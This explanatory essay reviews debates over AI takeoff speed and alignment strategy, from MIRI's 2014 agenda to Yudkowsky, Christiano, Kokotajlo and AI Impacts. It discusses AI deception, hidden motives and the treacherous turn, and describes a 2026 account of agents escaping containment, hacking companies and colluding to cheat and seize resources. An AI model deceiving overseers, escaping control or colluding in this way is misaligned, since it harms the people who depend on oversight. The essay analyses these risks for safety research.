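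The last topic was value learning. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible that anyone could write out human intentions in full, so an AI would have to learn them from examples. If the examples label happy people as good, the AI may learn to value human-shaped things that look happy, and build simple animatronic figures. As long as real people are the only smiling things around, it will behave the same as an AI that learned the right lesson. The difference appears once it can build the figures, which may be too late. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted an AI that would notice when its examples left a question open and ask its operators.

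### Why experiments came second

Experiments on the AI systems of 2014 had little place in this plan. To illustrate the problem, Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this trick, and Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligence to find far stranger ones.

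Soares and Fallenstein thought that good tests depend on theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can do this, but programmers can use the description to understand what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone relied on shortcuts. Nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, so they concentrated on questions that would matter whatever the design, and whether the system arrived in ten years or a hundred.

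People did not have to solve everything beforehand, because early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the work if people could trust them. Soares and Fallenstein therefore looked for problems that would be unsafe to hand over to those systems. Corrigibility was the clearest example, because an AI with a reason to deceive its makers is poorly suited to researching how to prevent deception. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because many other people already worked on it.

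A commenter in *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong discussion of the plan, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the technology existed. The commenter thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The radio experiment supports this view to some extent. Although it showed that tests can miss things, researchers learned this by experimenting on a very weak system.

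MIRI soon widened its interests. Taylor and colleagues (2016) described eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, many of which already interested mainstream researchers. Soares and Fallenstein gave a later version of the 2014 plan a narrower title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

### Would weaker systems teach anything?

The claim that developers get only one try has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that no informative weaker systems will exist, so the first AI to reveal the important problems will also be the first that can overpower humanity. The weak version is that some AI will be the first that can overpower humanity, even if people have learned a lot from many earlier ones.

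Only the strong version needs a discontinuity, as in Bostrom's scenario of a missing last component. If progress is continuous, the first dangerous system will have predecessors that are only slightly weaker. People may still learn little from them if the whole takeoff lasts a week, but the reason would be a lack of time.

The weak version is true at any speed, provided that AI eventually becomes able to overpower humanity. It is therefore hard to deny, but it leaves open how dangerous the first critical try will be. Suppose a superintelligence poses ten problems, any of which is fatal if people get it wrong, and they have an 80 percent chance of solving each by foresight alone. There is a first critical try however many of these problems appear early, but the chance of surviving it depends on that number. If people must foresee all ten, they survive 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). If five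 appear early, in systems too weak to do lasting harm, and people fix those five, they survive 33 percent of the time. If they can fix nine this way, the figure is 80 percent.

The treacherous turn fits gradual progress better than a sudden jump. It requires a period in which an AI understands its situation well enough to deceive people but can't yet defeat them, and a large enough jump would skip that period. Bostrom's argument is therefore a reason to distrust what people see in weaker systems, but it doesn't imply that there will be no weaker systems to study.

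### *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply

By 2022 Yudkowsky was explicitly defending the weak version. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he accepted that developers could gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from systems too weak to kill them. The critical try would come when an AI was capable enough to kill everyone if it were unaligned, for instance because it could build nanotechnology or hack enough computers to create something smarter than itself. He said he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought that people could work out how to align AI within a hundred years if they could start again after every disaster.

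He doubted whether the earlier lessons would carry over. Developers have to train an AI in safe conditions and then rely on it in dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear at lower levels of intelligence, and others may return after a patch seemed to fix them. He guessed that roughly half of all alignment problems would first appear after deliberate deception did. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory. But they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still worked on a much more capable system.

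Yudkowsky also expected sharp gains in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time. He cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people to leave as many descendants as possible, and for tens of thousands of years they behaved roughly that way. Then technology advanced in a short burst and people invented contraception. This argument goes beyond the weak version because it assumes a large last step before the critical try, which makes that try harder.

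Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that this prevents them from learning through experiments and failures beforehand. He said that Yudkowsky often blurred the two claims. For example, researchers could already study toy models of alignment failures, and they had standards for understanding the inside of AI systems that they could not yet meet. Iterative deployment, in which developers release successively stronger systems and learn from each, rests on the same hope.

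Christiano thought developers could avoid a drastic leap from safe training to dangerous use by continuing to train an AI as its intelligence gradually increased. He also thought researchers could study deception in advance. In his view, failing to solve it would be fatal regardless of any other problems, so researchers could solve it first and then study the rest. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's estimate if researchers can tell a real solution from an AI that has learned to hide its deception better, and if they still have time for the remaining problems.

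Christiano also objected to the idea of an AI that conceals its abilities while it waits. He argued that training rewards impressive work, so it should weed out systems that hold back. This makes hidden ability less likely, but an AI can do its best work and still hide its motives. Christiano conceded elsewhere in his reply that at some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training.

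Christiano proposed animal breeding as a better comparison than human evolution, because developers deliberately shape what they train. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme, it might not break down until far beyond that range.

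He was still worried about the outcome. He expected AI to transform the world within years of first having a large effect on it, with a real chance that this would take only months. He also thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to use what they could learn from weaker systems. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder without making the scientific problem much harder.

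Others took a position between the two. *Thoughts on List of Lethalities*, responding to item 12 of *AGI Ruin*, accepts that high intelligence is a large change from low intelligence but weakly disagrees with the discontinuity this seems to imply. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expected gradual, predictable improvement up to AGI and then a jump to superintelligence. On that view, the hard part would be stopping at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more capable than people. Researchers could learn a great deal from early systems and still face an untested jump to superintelligence.

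### The 2025 book and its critics

MIRI had lost hope that researchers would solve the problem in time. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for the institute, "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. Their central claim, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is that life on Earth will end if AI companies build AI that is smarter than humans at everything.

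The book's case for a single try uses the weak version. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Researchers have to do all their testing before that point, but their methods have to work afterward. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. The comparison holds however long the probe took to build. MIRI still expected a quick takeoff. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of MIRI's views, says that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence.

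Reviewers disagreed about how well the book supports its title. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but much less coherent, with premises that they never fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, called it the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom but complained it contains less evidence than its title suggests. Mechanize would have to stop much of its work if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, which doesn't make the founders' objections wrong but is a reason to check them carefully.

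Some critics said the book's case still depends on a radical discontinuity, even if it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. One thought it might be plausible without a discontinuity but saw no argument that made it certain. Another objection was that the world will have lived with steadily improving AI before it builds superintelligence, and will by then look different from today's world. Both points are fair. A probe that differs only slightly from a hundred earlier ones may well fail, but few engineers would call its failure certain. To get from "there is a first critical try" to "everyone dies", Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that the final step is large or that present methods are too poor to handle even a small one, and they rely heavily on the second claim.

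*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, 16 September 2026, describes a year in which AI agents misbehaved in full view. In May 2026 agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. In July they started hacking other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and to gain resources and internet access.

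These events are strong evidence against the claim that there will be no weaker systems to learn from. The agents broke out of confinement while they were still too weak to overpower anyone, and people survived to investigate. But for about two months after the first agents got out, developers elsewhere could have learned little from the failures. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that the incidents were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

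## What was the 2018 case for continuous takeoff?

How much people can learn from weaker AI systems depends on how capable those systems become before the first dangerous one exists. In *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018, Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. The day before, the research group AI Impacts had published a review with a similar conclusion, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The group also spent several years checking how often technologies of any kind have made sudden jumps.

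### Four years before one year

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires world output to double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because output normally at least doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

A four-year doubling of output means growth of about 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. In 2018 the world economy was growing by about 3 percent a year, doubling roughly every 25 years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected the same pattern at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling (9 percent a year) would come before a two-year one (41 percent). In the fast takeoff he argued against, growth would go from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without a period of growth around 30 percent.

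A slow takeoff in this sense brings large effects sooner than a fast one. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2050. In a fast takeoff, the economy of 2049 would be much like that of 2040, whereas in a slow one, world output would already have doubled within four years, perhaps between 2042 and 2046. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that the arrival date is not fixed. If smooth progress also delays superintelligence, the early effects may come no sooner. Christiano's claim is safe only if "sooner" is measured relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

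The definition also allows a takeoff that is short in calendar time, because smooth progress can still be very quick, as *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates. If AI can replace people at any task, world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows by 3 percent a year from 100 in year 0, when AI catches up.

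| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 90 | – |
| −3 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 403 | Just over 100% |

World output more than doubles in the four years to year 0 and doubles again in the year after, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet three years before AI matches humanity's output, it produces only about 4 percent as much, and world output grows no faster than some countries' output does in a good year. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as people, with no four-year doubling before it.

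Kokotajlo later looked for times when world output had doubled over some number of years without first doubling over four times as many. The three centuries after 1300 came close, because output doubled during them but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. Strictly, this was not an exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output then declined, so some of the later growth was recovery.

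### Slightly worse, slightly earlier

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to make, and that this slightly worse AI would affect economic growth and military power almost as much. If both claims are true, much of the transformation happens before the incredibly intelligent AI exists.

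He supported this with an economic argument. Suppose a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn enormous profits for six months. Similarly, a rival could have spent less, gained a considerable military advantage earlier, and used it to take the company's resources.

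Nearly everything people make has earlier, worse versions, but the argument depends mostly on the premise about their effects, which is false for some technologies. A bridge that stops nine tenths of the way across a river costs almost as much as a finished one and is useless for crossing. Christiano thought history mostly supported him and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be fairly well persuaded of a jump in AI if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in nuclear weapons. Most of the essay is about whether there is reason to think AI resembles the unfinished bridge.

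### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. The intermediate steps between chimps and humans took about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* calculates that the same share of AI's history since the mid-1950s is about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so the comparison, taken literally, would refute Christiano's forecast by leaving no time for a four-year doubling between that stage and human level. The essay admits that this comparison is forced.

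Christiano answered that natural selection had hardly been favouring the abilities that make humans powerful. A chimp's success depends very little on doing science, designing technology or building up knowledge over generations. Simple changes to its brain might have made it much better at these things, but selection would not have kept the changes unless they helped individual chimps to reproduce. Evolution can therefore improve reproductive fitness smoothly while other abilities change very abruptly.

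AI developers, by contrast, deliberately try to make their systems useful. If a small change would make a chimp-level system far better at research, they would want to make it immediately, so missed improvements should not pile up. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales leap once it has one, but a company that cared about profit would have set one up much sooner. Christiano expected the AI counterpart of a chimp to be nothing like a chimp, and almost certainly useful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

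AI Impacts gave much the same answer. If evolution favoured the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, it is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. The group said it would take the argument more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes at abilities that evolution had plausibly been selecting for, even indirectly.

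*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in Christiano's answer. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along. Nobody can rerun evolution to test this. The second is that developers will keep working on whatever makes AI more capable. This is true only to the extent that they can tell what makes a system useful and train for it directly. If they train for something easier to measure, usefulness could again increase abruptly as a by-product.

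The answer is also weaker for differences among people, such as the gap between von Neumann and his neighbours, because selection came closer to favouring technical ability in humans than in chimps. Still, Christiano gave a good reason not to infer the speed of AI progress from the speed of human evolution. The human case is still evidence for a jump, but it is weak evidence.

### Other ways to get a jump

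Bostrom and Yudkowsky had suggested that progress in AI might depend on a few missing insights. Christiano replied that technologies had rarely developed this way, and that earlier uses of AI, which seemed the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who expected a fast takeoff for their best historical examples. AI Impacts added that many inventions are simple but large jumps are rare, so even if intelligence turned out to be simple, someone would still have to show that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

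A related argument is that AI becomes vastly more useful the moment it becomes fully general. This is natural if you picture early AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks over time and disappears when the AI becomes general. Christiano thought that if generality is so valuable, designers will give up speed or spend more money to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. He suspected that researchers could already build an AI able to learn without limit, given enough time, but that it would be too slow to be worth building. He recognised that this reply works only if designers can get generality by giving up something else. If they need an idea that nobody has had, the argument is again about missing insights.

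He was less sure about the argument that understanding "clicks", so that a system goes from grasping very little to grasping nearly everything. He wrote that he didn't yet understand the argument and couldn't tell whether it had any merit.

On recursive self-improvement, Christiano agreed with the early writers that AI would lead to runaway growth. He denied that this implies a jump, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. In the 2021 discussion he imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again three months after that. AI Impacts doubted that the runaway growth would happen. It argued that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate the world, and it wanted to see quantitative models showing that this one would.

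Christiano did not say in his reply how long the mediocre stage would last, and he assumed that people would use mediocre systems when they had them. He acknowledged this assumption in 2021. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

The ease of copying software might also cause a jump. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first AGI could soon run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts compared this to a new audio player, which can spread to many machines but on each replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can enlarge an existing jump, but the group could not see how it would create one. Christiano similarly argued that although the AI of 2018 took a long time to put to use and very powerful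 AI might take very little, systems in between would take an intermediate time.

The last step to full automation could also cause a jump if people were still doing an essential part of the work. If machines did nine tenths of a job instantly and a person did the rest at the usual speed, the job would take a tenth as long as before, and removing the person would eliminate nearly all of the remaining time. Christiano expected that by the end, AI could already do the whole job, and the people still involved would only be improving the result modestly. That is plausible where companies can choose how much human help to use, but a person whose approval is required by law can remain a bottleneck until the law changes.

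These replies depend partly on how much people will invest. Christiano thought rapid progress was easier on a neglected technology than on one that had already received a lot of investment. But he expected people to see AGI coming and spend heavily on it, leaving few easy improvements for a latecomer to find.

AI Impacts made a more general argument about investment. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once they could fire a bullet at 500 metres per second, and the best existing guns reached only 100. Manufacturers would be willing to pay nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Bullet speed might then jump while buyers got hardly any more for their money. AI Impacts did not know how well the evidence supported this theory, but nuclear weapons seemed to fit it, since they greatly increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive without clearly making explosives more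 cost-effective. Such a jump in speed or explosive power would still endanger an opposing army, even if cost-effectiveness barely changed.

### How often has technology jumped?

According to most of these replies, a jump is possible, but expecting one requires a special reason. How strong that reason must be depends on how often jumps occur. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

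AI Impacts measured each discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

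It found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
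| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
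| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. That rate is too high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have been discontinuous. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of these would pass a stricter test of size and robustness, which would leave 8 percent.

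The yearly rate is far lower, averaging one large, robust discontinuity per trend every thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one on a given measure of AI over twenty years is about 2 percent. But people worry about many measures, such as AI's skill at hacking, persuasion and weapons design. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one jumps is about 18 percent.

Of the 39 large discontinuities, 32 were in features of products, such as the size of ships, and none were in the six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its job. Six trends are too few to show that discontinuities are rarer in measures of this kind, but they should be rarer if people steadily improve what they care about most. For example, the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its holds. *Discontinuous progress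 in history* (Grace, 2020) also notes that the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* assumes steady linear or exponential growth. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along an accelerating curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. An AI system that looks far ahead of a steady trend may likewise be close to an accelerating one.

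Two of the ten events fit poorly with Christiano's main argument. Aircraft had been improving gradually since 1903, but by the time they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic non-stop, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles had to make an even larger jump, because an unpowered object needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to fly that far. In both cases, slightly worse versions came first, as Christiano would expect, but they did not increase crossing speed at all because they could not fly far enough. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted the missile jump, so a discontinuity need not come as a surprise.

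The study included two trends from AI itself. The ratings of the best chess programs had no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce one in error rates either. The chess result is more informative, because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare with AlexNet's.

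### Planning for a world already changed

AI Impacts concluded in 2018 that no argument it had seen gave a convincing reason to think a large discontinuity was more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare. It considered the question open. It also thought that a decisive strategic advantage, or a single all-important moment of deployment, arguably required a large discontinuity, so planning for either was worthwhile only if such a jump was reasonably likely.

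Christiano expected that "incredibly powerful AI will emerge in a world where crazy stuff is already happening". By then, other companies, armies and governments would be using AI almost as capable as the newest system. This mattered for planning, he argued, because many people were devising strategies for a world much like that of 2018, except that one group was about to make a secret breakthrough.

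A breakthrough gives its owner a smaller advantage when rivals already have capable AI. Suppose an AI multiplies its owner's research output by 100. The owner has a hundredfold advantage over rivals who work without AI, but only a twofold advantage over rivals whose AI multiplies their output by 50.

The example assumes that rivals have the slightly worse systems, which continuity doesn't guarantee. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) thought someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considered this less likely.

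Christiano expected people to see that AI was transforming the world well before it could destroy them. They would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to respond. But he expected all this to happen within a few years of very rapid change, so he thought people could easily fail unless they had prepared in advance. He also didn't rule out a fast takeoff, and several years later he still gave it about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*.

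## How did safety researchers answer the 2018 case?

Some researchers accepted the case for a continuous takeoff and tried to clarify what it meant. Others accepted it but thought it offered little protection, and Yudkowsky and Soares rejected it. The common claim that slow takeoff became the default view in these years rests mostly on impressions. In late 2019 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, wrote that many people now disagreed with FOOM without sharing Hanson's views. Kokotajlo later suggested tentatively that most people thought roughly as Christiano did. Both were describing the people they argued with, and neither gave a count.

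Even a poll would have been hard to interpret. When Barnett asked people what they meant by a slow or fast takeoff, they often described something quite different from what he had assumed. He collected about a dozen definitions. Someone who thought economic growth would never pass 30 percent a year could say they didn't expect a fast takeoff, and so could someone who expected output to double in four years and then double again in one year.

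### Fast progress in small steps

Barnett argued that progress could be continuous without being slow. AI-generated pictures of faces, his example, went from crude and black-and-white in 2014 to nearly photorealistic by late 2018, though each research paper improved only a little on earlier ones. He also thought gradual progress could leave some countries far stronger than others. Rifles, for example, got slightly better every decade, yet countries that could make them had a large advantage over those that couldn't.

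He still thought continuity mattered for safety. If each AI was only slightly more capable than the systems monitoring it, developers could deal with misbehaviour as it arose. A failure would then look more like a bad product launch, such as Microsoft's launch of Windows Vista, than like world domination.

Readers objected that an AI could bide its time, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, while companies deployed more systems with the same fault, until the AIs together could overpower people. Companies would keep deploying them because each would earn money from its own systems while everyone shared the extra risk. Barnett expected some AIs to rebel too early and fail, which would give people a chance to learn. That is plausible if AIs misjudge their chances, but it would not expose the AIs that were still waiting.

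### Could a gradual takeoff still have a winner?

Christiano had compared the future to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted this comparison and still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

His evidence came from military history. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating everyone else in 1910. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

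One critic replied that the Germany of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the industry and trade that supplied its army did not yet exist. The critic added that the United States had roughly a 30-year technological advantage in Afghanistan and still failed politically. Another reader noted that the 30-year figure came from great powers, whereas an AI project spending a billion dollars a year made up only about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so a company with technology 30 years ahead of its time might still be far too small to conquer anyone.

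Kokotajlo also had to explain how a project could stay ahead of the rest of the world combined. He answered that it could use everything other projects published while keeping its own discoveries secret. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since they would still depend on people and institutions. Christiano objected that a project that refused to sell its technology would have less money for research and computing power. Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year while its parent company covered the losses. But if the economy was growing explosively, the investors who could afford such a project one year might be relatively poor the next. Christiano did agree that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

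A few months later Kokotajlo found a different mistake, one he thought his critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals who gain 100 ideas a year. If the rivals start finding ideas ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

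Kokotajlo reckons that a takeover at that speed would require a three-year lead, equivalent to 3,000 ideas. At the old speed, a 30-year lead was also equivalent to 3,000 ideas. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead a project needs, measured in years, but it shortens the lead the project already has by the same factor.

The project can avoid this if it produces most of its own progress. Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get most of the same acceleration, and its lead in time shrinks.

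Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that the corrected version supported nearly the opposite conclusion, at least for a takeoff spread over many projects. He still thought a company that did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that a company would not have to defeat its government in a war if it could gain control through lobbying and activism. Neither point depends on the mistaken argument, but he gave no model for the 30 percent figure.

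### Danger before growth

In 2020 Kokotajlo objected to defining a takeoff by world output. He was more concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, and he argued that this point could easily come before economic growth accelerates.

To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheap enough to do many people's jobs, and companies have to design new products and build factories. But a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to bring a political faction to power. An unaligned AI might need even less influence than that. If governments were already ignoring the few researchers who were worried about it, it would only have to persuade those governments to keep ignoring them.

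Kokotajlo again looked to history, noting that European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, while on his reading world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population grew 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries, and world population growth roughly doubled. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported him less than he had thought.

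His main argument, which doesn't depend on the precedent, is that growth and loss of control are separate effects of AI and either could come first. A reader added that technologies such as electricity can slow growth for a while, because businesses have to reorganise before they benefit. Christiano still expected growth to come first, partly because companies could develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies.

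Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, such as whether there are warning signs, whether people take the risk seriously and whether several projects are still competing. These conditions matter more for planning than world output does, but they are much harder to measure.

### What the chimpanzees left open

Christiano had argued that humans overtook chimpanzees so abruptly because evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that make humans powerful. Ngo criticised this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), but he became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. He explained that his criticism was an objection to Christiano's objection to one piece of evidence for rapid self-improvement, so it could not change the overall assessment much.

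By September 2021 Ngo was defending a more specific version of Christiano's argument. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he argued that chimpanzees had no accumulating culture while they were evolving, so they faced little selection for applying general intelligence to technology. Once such a culture exists, that selection becomes much stronger.

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" line by line the same month. In his comments, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he accepted that developers will aim for usefulness in a way that evolution did not. But evolution had produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal adapted to the life of an ape. Yudkowsky took this as proof that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once, and he expected that AI developers could find such a change too.

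Humans are evidence that this is possible, but not that developers will find the change before less general systems have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky acknowledged that current methods of training AI might follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did, but he thought Christiano was treating that path as the default without justifying it.

He also denied that an AI with nearly all the right components would have nearly all the impact. For example, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. Even a steady gain in ability could change an AI's behaviour suddenly. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to wait, but it may act as soon as it can hide everything.

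### Why they could not agree on a bet

Christiano joined the conversation that evening and asked what Yudkowsky's view predicted about the next few years. They disagreed most clearly about whether there would be economic signs that something dramatic was coming. Yudkowsky expected world growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulation would hold back most of the benefits of AI, citing vaccines, which researchers could already design in a day but had to wait years for permission to sell. In his view, an AI would have little effect on output until it was powerful enough to get around such obstacles.

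Christiano thought there was plenty of room for growth in factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and that some countries would allow it. He thought it very likely that the world economy would grow 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe. He also predicted that annual spending on AI research and the hardware for it would rise from about $100 billion to perhaps trillions. Yudkowsky said this sounded close to impossible on his own view.

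They also disagreed about whether past trends could predict the decisive ability. Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task was falling, or how much results improved for the same money. These trends could help show when AI would overtake people at AI research and how quickly it would improve after that. He reasoned that if one system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first.

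Yudkowsky doubted that any such graph would capture what mattered. He expected the decisive system to be a strange prototype, perhaps in a corner of the field where few people were investing. The Wright brothers, for example, built their aircraft with a tiny fraction of what people were spending on transport. Christiano still expected investors to have crowded into every important part of AI by then. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if investors went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

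The best candidate for a bet was Codex, OpenAI's system for writing computer code. Christiano predicted that its income would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved enormously and programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He was willing to consider betting on "literally anything else" besides Christiano's forecast. But they couldn't agree on how to score a bumpy rise, and Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could keep income low even if the product became much more valuable.

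Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground on the stock market to other companies involved in AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, so this could not settle anything between them. (Nvidia instead became one of the most valuable companies in the world.)

The underlying difficulty was that Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions were about the very end. His view allowed for self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar market for AI companions before then. Christiano remarked that Yudkowsky could not win a bet on growth until the world was ending. Yudkowsky also claimed that events kept catching people like Christiano off guard, and Christiano objected that Yudkowsky had made few forecasts that could have failed.

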